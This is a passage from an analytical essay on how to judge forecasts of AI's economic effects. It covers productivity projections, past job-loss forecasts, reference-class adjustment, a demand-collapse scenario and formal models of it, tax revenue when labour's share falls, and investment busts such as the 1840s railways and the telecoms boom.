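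US productivity figures make that hard to believe. In the decade before 2025, output per hour grew by roughly 1.4 percent a year. If AI had been supplying 1 point of that since 2017, everything else that raises productivity, from education to better machinery, would have supplied less than half a point. The comparison is rough, because PwC's figure is for GDP, and part of that gain could have come from people working more hours. But the forecast also has the gains starting too early, since very few firms used anything like today's AI before 2023.

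Growth has picked up since then. After rising about 2.7 percent in 2025, productivity rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a higher figure from the same agency because it uses the annualised rate, which is what growth would be if the latest quarter's pace continued for a year. Productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, so the 2.1 percent figure is the better guide.

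PwC had expected manufacturing and transport to gain most, but in manufacturing the annualised rate for that quarter was only 0.3 percent. One quarter is too short to test that forecast, but language models have so far been more useful in offices than in factories, which few people foresaw in 2017.

It is also unclear how much of the recent growth comes from AI. *The economic impact of AI*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, attributes part of the US upturn since 2023 to oil and gas production and part to the technology industry itself. Jones also points to strong growth in service industries that use technology, and considers it plausible that AI explains some of it.

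Even if AI has raised US output by 2 percent by the end of 2026, which is near the top of what the finance chiefs' survey implies for 2025 and 2026 together, it would then have to add about 2.9 percentage points to growth each year for four years to reach 14.5 percent in 2030. That is nearly twice what Goldman Sachs projected for the best decade. It is possible if AI keeps improving quickly, but it would be a sharp break from anything in the data.

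PwC hedged its projection by describing the figure as the potential "size of the economic prize" and warning that wars, trade policy or financial busts might hide it. It also conceded that it couldn't tell how much AI would add to the usual rate of growth and how much it would only maintain that rate as gains from older technologies faded. If AI only maintained the usual rate, PwC could still call its projection correct relative to a baseline without AI, but a finance ministry that had added 14 percent to its revenue forecast would collect less than it expected.

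The McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018) is harder to fault so far. It projected that AI would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth through 2030, but that the gains would start slowly, with AI's contribution in 2030 at least three times that of the first five years. It also projected that about 70 percent of companies would use some form of AI by 2030. Firms in the four-country executive survey that Imas cites have already reached that share, though most saw no effect on productivity.

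Adoption is therefore ahead of McKinsey's schedule, but the economic effect has yet to appear on anything near the projected scale. This is partly because a firm counts as "using AI" whether it is rebuilding a claims department or letting a few people draft emails, so the number of firms using AI is a poor measure of how much work AI does in them.

### Job-loss forecasts have failed too

The most famous warning came in March 1964, when a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Johnson a memo called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers combined with automatic machines would soon produce almost without limit and need fewer and fewer workers. They believed jobs could then no longer be the main way of distributing income, so they asked for a guaranteed income for everyone.

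US unemployment averaged 5.2 percent that year and fell to 3.5 percent by 1969. Tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War contributed a lot to the fall, so the late 1960s don't clearly show how automation affected jobs. But more than half a century later, the great majority of American adults under retirement age still work for a living. The group had assumed machines would advance much faster than they did, and hadn't allowed for how much more people would want to buy as they got richer.

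*The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013), is remembered for a forecast it didn't make. With the help of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to rate 702 occupations. The model put about 47 percent of US employment in occupations with more than a 70 percent chance of being automatable, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They said they weren't estimating how many jobs would disappear, but many news reports announced that robots would take half of all jobs. By 2025, US payrolls had grown by more than 20 million.

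Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, examined the tasks within each job and estimated that 9 percent of jobs, on average, were at high risk. The same distinction between jobs and tasks separates Aghion and Bunel's estimate from Goldman Sachs's. Pessimistic readers of the 47 percent figure and optimistic readers of PwC's 14 percent figure both mistook a measure of what technology could do for a prediction of what would happen.

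Job-loss forecasts for today's AI could still be right, because AI can now do work that the machines of 1964 couldn't, such as writing a contract. But forecasts of mass unemployment and forecasts of a boom are both unproved. Forecasters of either should tell readers which jobs will be affected, by when, and what the workers will do next.

### Official forecasts lean towards optimism

AI projections usually build on ordinary growth forecasts, which have their own bias. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts in 33 countries with results and found that governments overestimated growth on average. The error was under half a percentage point one year ahead and nearly two points at three years. It was larger during booms, when officials assumed that the boom would continue.

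Forecasters are especially bad at predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Private economists as a group had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before. Official forecasters did no better. Both groups also missed strong booms, which suggests that they are slow to move away from normal growth in either direction. A smooth ten-year AI growth path also leaves out recessions, although most economies have at least one in a decade.

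Over-optimistic forecasts can do economic damage. In *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2018), Beaudry and Willems tested whether such forecasts cause trouble or merely come before it. They used the fact that the International Monetary Fund rotates its country team leaders, some of whom are habitually more optimistic than others. Countries assigned a more optimistic leader were more likely to have recessions and budget problems a few years later. Governments, firms and households had apparently borrowed against income that didn't arrive, and a government that borrows in expectation of an AI boom runs the same risk.

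Part of the bias comes from incentives. Frankel found it was worse in euro-area countries, whose governments had to keep deficits under a limit and could make their forecast deficits meet it by predicting more growth. Chile had independent panels estimate its long-run growth and copper revenue, and its official forecasts weren't too optimistic, even in booms. One country is weak evidence, but it fits the euro-area result.

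Private forecasters have a different incentive, which is to attract publicity. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied twenty years of US growth forecasts and found that the firms that gain most from publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. A forecaster gains a reputation when a bold forecast comes true and loses little when it fails, because people soon forget it. This rewards extremely pessimistic forecasts as much as extremely optimistic ones.

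Long-range forecasters face little pressure to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no evidence that anyone connected with the best-known long-range studies had ever gone back to check them. Businesses may also publish a forecast to sell something. In its report, PwC offers to help clients benefit from the growth it forecasts and tells them that "Doing nothing is not a feasible option." AI companies use expected growth to raise money, and their critics have a financial motive too, because they sell books. These motives don't make a forecast wrong, but they are a reason to ask whether the forecaster has published earlier predictions and how they turned out.

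### Adjust a projection towards its reference class

A reference class is a group of comparable past cases whose outcomes serve as a starting estimate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a way to use one in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). Start from the average of the class, then move towards the specific forecast only as far as such forecasts have deserved in the past:

adjusted estimate = class average + weight × (projection − class average)

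A weight of 1 accepts the projection as it stands, and a weight of 0 ignores it.

For AI, the obvious class is earlier technologies that spread through the whole economy. Nicholas Crafts estimated the contributions of steam and electricity in papers published in 2002 and 2004, and Byrne, Oliner and Sichel did the same for information technology in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). Each estimate combines the extra output from giving workers more of the new equipment with the gains in efficiency that came with it. The figures are in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. They are rounded, and the long-period figures are averages across the papers' sub-periods.

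| Technology | Long period | Best period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 0.3 (1830–1910) | 0.4 (1850–70) |
| Electricity, United States | 0.6 (1899–1929) | 1.0 (1919–29) |
| Information technology, United States | 0.9 (1974–2012) | 1.5 (1995–2004) |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Goldman Sachs's projection of 1.5 points a year for ten years equals the best stretch of the best case. That makes it ambitious but not absurd. Here is what happens to it under different weights:

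| Weight on the projection | Towards the long-period average (0.6) | Towards the best-period average (1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Which column to use depends on what the reader needs. Goldman Sachs's ten-year period starts only once about half of businesses have adopted AI, so the best periods are the fair comparison for its claim. Someone writing a budget for 2027 to 2036 doesn't know whether those years will be among the best, and should lean towards the long-period average. With a weight of one half, that budget would assume output per hour 11 percent higher after ten years, compared with 16 percent in the original projection.

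Nobody has measured how much weight AI growth forecasts deserve. Long-range economic forecasts have a poor record, so a weight much above one half is hard to defend. A reader who thinks the forecaster's model is unusually good can choose a higher weight, and any disagreement is then about a stated number.

The same adjustment that lowers a forecast of 1.5 points a year also raises low estimates. Acemoglu's figure is about 0.1 points a year once converted from TFP to labour productivity. Moving it halfway towards the reference class raises it to between 0.35 and 0.55.

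The class contains only three cases, all famous because they succeeded. Including nuclear power, which enthusiasts in the 1950s expected to transform the economy, would lower the average. Historians' estimates of what each technology contributed also include some growth that other inventions would have produced if steam or computers had never existed. Selecting successes and counting this growth both make the averages too high as estimates of what a new technology adds to the no-AI baseline. Railways and telephone networks, whose builders overestimated demand, belong in a separate class for judging investment.

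The time each technology took to reach its peak contribution also varied. Steam's contribution peaked some eighty to a hundred years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Electricity's peaked about forty years after the first power stations, and computing's about twenty-five years after the microprocessor. If the delays keep shrinking, AI's best decade may come soon, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting dates.

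### The objection that AI has no reference class

Past technologies may be a poor guide to AI's economic effects if AI speeds up invention itself. AI can already do some of the work of research, whereas steam engines couldn't design better steam engines. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, made this case in November 2026. The Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) reports that he said AI "could supercharge idea generation" and might keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned of widespread job losses.

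The tournament results give the objection some support. Forecasters who expected AI to progress at an ordinary pace were wrong about the Olympiad, and they could be wrong about growth in the same way.

But people have often said that the old rules no longer applied. The signatories of the 1964 memo thought so, and so did many investors in the late 1990s. Some technology may eventually prove them right, but the feeling of being in a new era has been a bad guide to whether one has begun. And if AI really has no precedent, the range of outcomes should widen to include both an unprecedented boom and unprecedented damage, and novelty alone is no reason to expect the boom.

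To put the objection into numbers, suppose AI adds 1 point a year unless its progress is rapid. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance on average. If rapid progress would add 16 points a year, as in Korinek and Suh's fastest run, the weighted average of the two cases is about 3.1 points. If it would add 1.3 points, roughly what the surveyed economists expect, the average is about 1.04.

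The argument over whether AI is unprecedented is therefore mostly about how much very capable AI would raise growth once it existed, which can't be answered directly from any past case. Planning on an average of 3.1 would also be a mistake, because growth would be far from it in either case. A planner who takes the objection seriously does better to keep the ordinary and unprecedented cases separate, adjusting the ordinary one towards the record and preparing for the other separately.

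## Trace the effects on spending, prices and tax revenue

Most projections of AI-led growth stop at the first effect, which is that firms produce the same things with less labour. But the people who did that work were also customers and taxpayers, and data centres compete with other buyers for chips and electricity. The resulting changes in spending, tax revenue and prices are second-order effects. An analyst can trace one by writing down each step as a separate claim, asking what would make it follow from the step before, and looking for anything that could stop it.

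### From layoffs to lower spending

Suppose firms automate, the workers they lay off buy less, and the businesses that lose those sales lay off more people. How far this goes depends on how much of each loss passes to the next round. If automation first cuts total spending by 1 percent, and each round of lost sales causes another half as large, the losses are 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2 percent:

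total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − share passed on)

If spending first falls by 1 percent and 80 percent of each fall is passed on to the next round, the total fall is 5 percent. Spending would keep falling without levelling off only if each round were at least as large as the last. Savings, unemployment benefits and new jobs all reduce the share passed on.

The best-known account of such a spiral is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which the small equity research firm Citrini Research published with the investor Alap Shah in February 2026. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reports that the post launching it had 19 million views in a day. Its preface, reprinted in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". The essay takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, and Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity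 Boom AND an Economic and Market Crash?* sets out the chain:

1. AI agents take over white-collar work. They also find customers the best price for everything from insurance to food delivery, which ruins the businesses that lived on commissions and automatic renewals.
2. Companies spend most of what they save on wages on more AI.
3. Laid-off professionals move into service jobs and gig work, where the extra competition pushes down pay.
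4. Consumer spending drops, because the top fifth of earners had accounted for about 65 percent of it. The $13 trillion mortgage market comes under strain.
5. A recession begins in the second quarter of 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, and US shares are 38 percent below their peak of October 2026.

Meanwhile, nominal GDP keeps growing at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. Citrini calls this "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches most people.

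### Testing the links

The first problem with Citrini's unemployment figure is how quickly unemployment would have to rise to reach it. The rate was 4.28 percent when the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) wrote its reply, so Citrini's figure implies a rise of about 6 points, or roughly 10 million people, in little more than two years. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites surveys in which US workers used generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and saved 1.4 to 2.2 percent of all their working hours. Even if employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved and nobody found new work, the savings would have to be about three or four times as large to produce Citrini's unemployment rate.

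That is a reason to doubt the date, but it doesn't show that AI has eliminated no jobs. Most studies have found no clear fall in employment in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen reanalyzed the data behind two of them and found margins of error too wide to rule out that all the saved time had turned into lost jobs.

Citadel Securities adds that automating white-collar work would take far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. This would slow the chain while chips and electricity stay scarce. Habit slows it too. Raghuram Rajan and Akhil Rajan, in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, point out that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States worked until the 1980s.

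Lower prices could offset some of the lost spending. If AI makes insurance cheaper, households can spend the difference on something else, and their savings buy more. Whether prices fall depends on competition. The Rajans describe one future in which a few AI companies charge high prices and keep most of the gains, and another in which rival models are nearly interchangeable and the cost savings reach customers. They think current trends favour the second. But cheaper goods do little for someone who has lost a salary and has a mortgage payment fixed in dollars.

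The money firms save on wages also goes to somebody. Owners of capital tend to spend a smaller share of extra income than workers do, but as Citadel Securities points out, they still spend some of it, and they can invest the rest. If workers would have spent $90 of every $100 and owners spend $40, demand holds up only if the $50 difference pays for new investment or government spending. Citrini's scenario includes plenty of investment, which makes its collapse in demand harder to explain.

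The scenario's GDP figure is even harder to accept. Every dollar of GDP is also a dollar that someone spent and a dollar that someone earned, so GDP can't grow quickly while total spending collapses. Carson Group notes that employees receive just over half of national income and corporate profits make up less than 10 percent. If income grew by 8 percent while everything except profits stood still, profits would have to rise by more than 80 percent. Carson Group asks why shares would crash in that case. Investors might expect the profits not to last, so this objection isn't decisive, but the scenario's figures are still inconsistent.

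This accounting rules out Citrini's combination of numbers but not a slump, because the accounts still balance if spending and GDP fall together. Carson Group partly concedes this when it says that firms would stop investing if their customers were unemployed, and that growth would slow.

Citrini mostly leaves out how governments and central banks would respond. Carson Group expects the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates to zero and Congress to send households money. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) makes the stronger argument that monetary policy would work normally even if machines did most of the work, because an economy with so much to invest in would put new money to use. Both are right that policymakers would respond, but a response can come too late or be too small. In 2009 US unemployment reached 10 percent even though the Federal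 Reserve had cut its rate almost to zero the year before and Congress had passed a large stimulus.

Shearing (2026), in *On that AI "doom loop"*, finds thought experiments like Citrini's useful but thinks this one overstates the likely damage. That seems fair for the scenario as written. Assessing whether a milder version could happen requires a model that includes demand, which the task-based formula doesn't.

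### What formal models of the loop require

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms would keep automating even if they could all see that it was destroying their market, because each firm keeps the whole saving from its own layoffs but bears only a fraction of the resulting lost sales. In an industry with N equal firms, that fraction is 1/N.

In their illustrative case, a worker costs $100 and AI does the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the $70 not recovered on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If the industry has a hundred firms, the one that automated loses 35 cents of those sales.

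In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop at some point. With many competitors, they automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits. On these numbers, profits end up the same as before anyone automated, while workers have lost income. Better AI increases the excess automation, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals. A monopolist wouldn't over-automate, because it would bear the full loss of sales.

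The result reverses if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs. Automation then creates customers, and firms do too little of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, because displaced workers have usually suffered lasting earnings losses.

The paper's model supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. It is good evidence that competition can push automation too far, but weak evidence that GDP would shrink. In the basic version, firms always sell everything they make and weak demand lowers prices, so output never falls. That version also assumes that owners spend nothing in the industry. With the same illustrative numbers but no adjustment costs, total spending stops falling once owners spend half of what automation saves.

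*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) presents a model in which GDP can shrink. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save much of their income, and a larger share of it as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so people who want work can be unable to find it. AI lets firms use capital for more tasks, which raises both what the economy could produce and owners' share of income.

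Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate, meaning the interest rate minus inflation, where it was. Since workers spend exactly what they earn, the owners' income has to equal what owners spend and invest. At an unchanged interest rate, they have no reason to spend or invest more in total. Their income therefore stays the same in dollars, and it can become a larger share of the economy only if the economy gets smaller:

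new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share

In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the capital share rises from 40 to 43 percent, so output falls by 7 percent. Workers' income falls by about 12 percent because they get a smaller share of a smaller output.

With the same advance in AI, policy alone determines whether there is a boom or a slump. If the central bank instead does whatever keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by 10 percent. Workers' spending drops at first but ends up higher than before.

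Fornaro and Wolf stress that they aren't predicting a slump, and they chose their numbers to illustrate the mechanism. They also leave out faster scientific discovery, which could encourage owners to spend and invest more. But they show that a central bank could fail to reach full employment even if it wants to, because the interest rate needed for full employment falls after the first wave of investment and the bank may not be able to cut far enough. This happens rather easily in their simulation, where the real rate on bonds starts at only half a percent and can't go below zero. With inflation at 2 percent, a central bank can cut the real rate to about minus 2 percent.

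Taken together, the models imply that the loop lowers output only when all of these conditions hold:

- AI moves income from workers to owners faster than displaced workers find comparable pay.
- Owners spend and invest less of that income than workers would have spent.
- Wages and prices adjust slowly.
- The central bank and the government fail to replace the missing spending.

The first three are plausible if AI spreads quickly. The fourth is plausible for a year or two but hard to sustain for a decade, so a recession during that decade is more plausible than a permanent slump.

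In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes two more extreme versions. In the first, most people have no income and the owners already have all they want, so firms cut production although they could make more than ever. In the second, a model by Benzell and colleagues, automation leads people to save less, and the economy runs down its stock of capital. Neither requires a mistake by the central bank, but both require AI to replace most human work.

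### Prices may rise before they fall

Building AI uses resources before it saves any. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that demand from AI has been pushing prices up for two years. Memory chips cost substantially more, consumer electronics prices have risen in turn, and energy prices show signs of being affected. Citadel Securities put AI investment at $650 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, with about 2,800 data centres planned. It also found that the prices of AI-related commodities had risen 65 percent since January 2023.

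Borrowing can also become more expensive, as companies that need money for data centres compete with everyone else for loans. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, the interest rate consistent with full employment rises during the investment boom, then falls below its starting level.

More expensive chips alone may not cause much inflation. If electronics make up 2 percent of household spending and their price rises by 20 percent, the overall price level rises once, by 0.4 percent. Higher electricity prices matter more because almost every business buys electricity.

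Fornaro and Wolf found another source of inflation that doesn't depend on data centres. When AI takes over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, so keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real wages fall through rising prices instead. Productivity gains push prices down, but they build slowly because firms first have to install the new equipment. The central bank could face fast productivity growth, a weak job market and high inflation at once.

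Kevin Warsh, by contrast, argued before he became chairman of the Federal Reserve that the productivity gains from AI leave room to cut interest rates without causing inflation, according to Axios. His reasoning is sound for an economy that already has the gains, because firms that can produce more at lower cost can meet extra demand without raising prices. The recent rise in US productivity supports his view only if AI caused it.

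The two views differ mainly on timing. Citadel Securities expects AI investment to raise inflation in the near term and the productivity gains to lower it later. If that order is right, cutting interest rates now in anticipation of the gains would add demand before the economy can meet it.

The long-run effects are less clear. Liberty Street Economics asks whether AI will raise the economy's capacity once or make it grow faster permanently. Permanently faster growth would probably keep interest rates higher, because people who expect to be richer save less and firms want to invest more. Lenzu, who studies AI and monetary policy, also expects that AI may shift potential output and the interest rate consistent with it.

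Inflation can affect real GDP, even though the measure strips out price changes. The central bank is the main defence against a fall in spending, and it will hesitate to cut rates while prices are rising quickly. In Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, a central bank that insists on stable prices from the start has to accept lower employment. A projection that assumes full employment therefore also assumes that inflation won't keep the central bank from supporting spending.

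### More GDP doesn't always mean more tax revenue

In the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios, GDP grows more than seven times as fast as it does now. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in a 2026 NPR report that such growth would give governments options "unimaginable today". Whether governments receive the revenue to fund those options depends on who earns the new income, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits.

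In an illustrative example, a government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent, and AI reduces the labour share from 60 to 45 percent. Revenue falls from 24 percent of GDP (0.60 × 30 + 0.40 × 15) to 21.75 percent (0.45 × 30 + 0.55 × 15). The table sets GDP without AI at 100.

| | Without AI | AI, large gain | AI, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 100 | 132 | 103 |
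| Labour income | 60 | 59.4 | 46.4 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72.6 | 56.7 |
| Tax on labour | 18 | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 28.7 | 22.4 |
| Change in revenue | | +20% | −7% |

GDP has to be about 10 percent higher to keep revenue where it was (24 ÷ 21.75 = 1.103). With the large gain, workers as a group earn almost what they did before, and nearly all the new revenue comes from capital. With the small gain, the government collects less while more people need its help.

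Even the large gain can leave the government short of revenue. If spending on health care, pensions and public salaries grows in line with GDP, the government needs 24 percent of a GDP of 132, or 31.7, but collects 28.7, a shortfall of 2.25 percent of GDP.

Raising the tax on capital from 15 to about 19 percent would close the revenue gap, if owners didn't respond by investing less or moving their profits abroad. The example's biggest simplification is that it holds tax rates fixed. Governments change their tax laws, and tax rates on capital vary a great deal. A finance ministry can still use the example to see what would happen if it did nothing.

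The US federal government gets about three quarters of its tax revenue from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of the total and individual income tax brings in 49 percent. Only about a fifth of the individual income tax comes from business and investment income.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) shows that the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of output approaches 100 percent. If workers earned 5 percent of national income, a 50 percent tax on wages would raise 2.5 percent of national income.

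Korinek and Lockwood recommend shifting towards taxes on consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, because people pay it whatever the source of the money they spend. It also doesn't penalise investment. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the government would have to offset their burden through transfers or by making the tax progressive.

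In a more distant future where AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly everything, consumption taxes would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a growing stock, since taking too much stops the growth and taking too little leaves people with no benefit. In a simple version of the problem, the best yearly tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent.

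The two teams disagree about taxing automation itself. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want a charge on each task a firm automates, equal to the sales its rivals lose. They argue that a basic income paid to everyone would raise living standards but wouldn't change any firm's decision to automate. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now, because these would discourage useful investment. Most of the disagreement comes from what each team left out. Korinek and Lockwood looked at taxes as a way to raise money and set aside their use to correct harmful behaviour, which is the purpose of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax.

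Fornaro and Wolf propose cutting taxes on labour, or subsidising employment, so that firms keep hiring and workers keep spending. That would further reduce the government's main source of revenue, which would already be shrinking. In their model, a tax on owners makes up the difference.

### Which omissions could reverse the conclusion

Every projection leaves things out, and most omissions do little harm. A reader can find the ones that matter by stating the conclusion as a number compared with a threshold, such as "revenue will be higher than without AI", and then recalculating with the largest plausible estimate of the missing effect. If the result stays on the same side of the threshold, the conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin. Otherwise, the projection doesn't support its conclusion until it accounts for that effect.

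The first three rows below use the examples above. The last supposes that household incomes rise by 3 percent.

| Conclusion | Omitted effect | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue rises, with GDP 32% higher | Lower labour share | +32% | +20% | Trims |
| Revenue rises, with GDP 3% higher | Lower labour share | +3% | −7% | Reverses |
| Automation raises output | Weak demand, real interest rate unchanged | +10% | −7% | Reverses |
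| Households can buy more | Dearer electronics | +3% | +2.6% | Trims |

The same omission is more likely to overturn a projection when the projected gain is small. The first two rows have the same fall in the labour share and differ only in the size of the GDP gain. A recession that reduced output by 1 percent would more than cancel Acemoglu's projected gain of 0.66 percent for as long as it lasted, while Goldman Sachs's projected gain of 1.5 points a year would offset it within a year.

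It also helps to ask whether the missing effect only shrinks the gain or can cause a loss. A fall in spending can turn a gain into a loss and may then lead to further falls in spending, while slower adoption can only reduce or delay the gain. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, with the tax rates used above, the same advance in AI raises tax revenue by about 8 percent if the central bank maintains full employment and lowers it by about 9 percent if the bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged.

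The period matters as well. A two-year slump may barely change a projection for 2040, but it could ruin a budget for 2028.

Pessimistic scenarios have to pass the same test. Citrini left out most of the policy response, and in Fornaro and Wolf's model, leaving that out is enough to turn a boom into a slump.

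## Test for an investment bust

A slump can start when investors spend money on a technology faster than it can earn the money back, even if the technology later does everything its supporters hoped. A sound productivity forecast therefore doesn't rule out such a slump. This kind of slump is more familiar than the crisis Citrini imagines, which starts because AI works too well.

### How a technology can succeed while its investors lose

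Companies build for the demand they expect. Suppose a company owns 100 data centres and expects demand to grow by 40 percent, so it builds 40 more. The next year it expects growth of only 20 percent, so it builds 28. Its orders to builders and chip suppliers have fallen by 30 percent, even though its customers are using more AI than before.

Heavy use doesn't guarantee profits either. The Rajans expect AI companies to compete on price, which would be good for output but bad for whoever paid for the data centres.

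Share prices fall when investors change their minds, often well before anyone stops building, and households that own shares then spend less. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that US consumption changes by about 2.7 cents for each dollar of share wealth gained or lost. By that estimate, rising share prices produced about half of the 2 percent growth in US consumption in 2025, and a $10 trillion fall in share wealth would cut spending by $270 billion a year, or about 0.8 percent of GDP.

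If AI companies can't repay their debts, lenders lose money too and may then lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI, which can turn a slowdown into a crisis. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, considers this much harder to assess than the effects of lower share prices and lower investment.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's early railways paid good dividends, and in the mid-1840s investors rushed to fund more of them. A buyer usually paid a small deposit on each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company could demand as building went on. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about 7 percent of national income. By then share prices had been falling for two years, so many shareholders had to find cash for the instalments while their shares lost value. By 1850 railway shares had fallen to about a third of their 1845 peak. The number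 of people building railways fell from about 250,000 to about 60,000 in three years.

Meanwhile the network grew from about 2,400 miles in 1845 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passenger numbers roughly doubled. Revenue rose, but not enough to pay for so much new track. Crafts estimates that steam made its largest contribution to British productivity between 1850 and 1870, just after investors had taken their losses.

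Railway investment contributed to the financial crisis of 1847, but so did a bad harvest, which forced Britain to pay for expensive imported grain. Railway investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, could still have avoided their mistake. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has studied both this boom and the telecoms boom, argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that reliable figures available at the time showed there wouldn't be enough demand to produce the expected profits.

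### Telecoms around 2000

In the late 1990s telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many justified this by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a figure the US Department of Commerce repeated in a 1998 report. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then both at AT&T's research laboratories, checked the claim against network data. They found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but otherwise it was roughly doubling every year.

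Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year and almost 25,000-fold over four years, compared with 16-fold over four years if it doubles every year. The faster rate made almost any amount of cable look reasonable, although nobody built enough to carry that much traffic.

In July 2002 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that telecoms companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value and that nearly 500,000 people had lost their jobs. WorldCom, whose internet subsidiary had promoted the 100-day claim, went bankrupt that month. The US had a mild recession from March to November 2001, but unemployment kept rising until mid-2003, from 3.9 percent to 6.3 percent. Federal revenue fell by 12 percent between 2000 and 2003, partly because of tax cuts.

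Information technology contributed most to US productivity growth from 1995 to 2004, a period that includes the entire dot-com crash. Someone who predicted in 1998 that computers and the internet would bring a decade of fast productivity growth was right, but a finance ministry that expected that growth to be steady would still have been badly short of money in 2002.

### The size of the AI build-out and its debts

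*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, which is already a larger share than the telecoms build-out reached. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) also treats AI as an infrastructure boom, not just a software one. Van Nieuwerburgh, a Columbia economist, expects the United States to spend more than $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That averages about 3.6 percent of GDP a year, half of Britain's peak in 1847 but sustained for much longer.

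At first the largest technology companies could pay for this out of their earnings. In the third quarter of 2025, as Liberty Street Economics reports, they spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations for the first time. The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 shows how much they and others have borrowed since. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, gives these figures from it:

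- Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, up to October. In the whole of 2023 they issued $130 billion.
- This borrowing makes up about 31 percent of bonds issued by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.
- More than $1.1 trillion of such public debt is outstanding. Private loans come on top of that and are harder to count.

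Adding guarantees and leases that haven't started yet could bring the total above $3 trillion, according to *聯儲局調查*, an account of the same report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

Some of the investment is also circular. A chip designer may buy shares in a small data-centre company and promise that company's lenders that the chips pledged as collateral will keep a certain value. The small company then borrows money to buy the designer's chips. If demand is weaker than expected, the designer loses sales, loses money on the shares it bought and has to honour its promise, all at the same time. The Federal Reserve notes that big companies may be able to absorb such losses and so protect the lenders, but that they could also lose far more than their balance sheets show.

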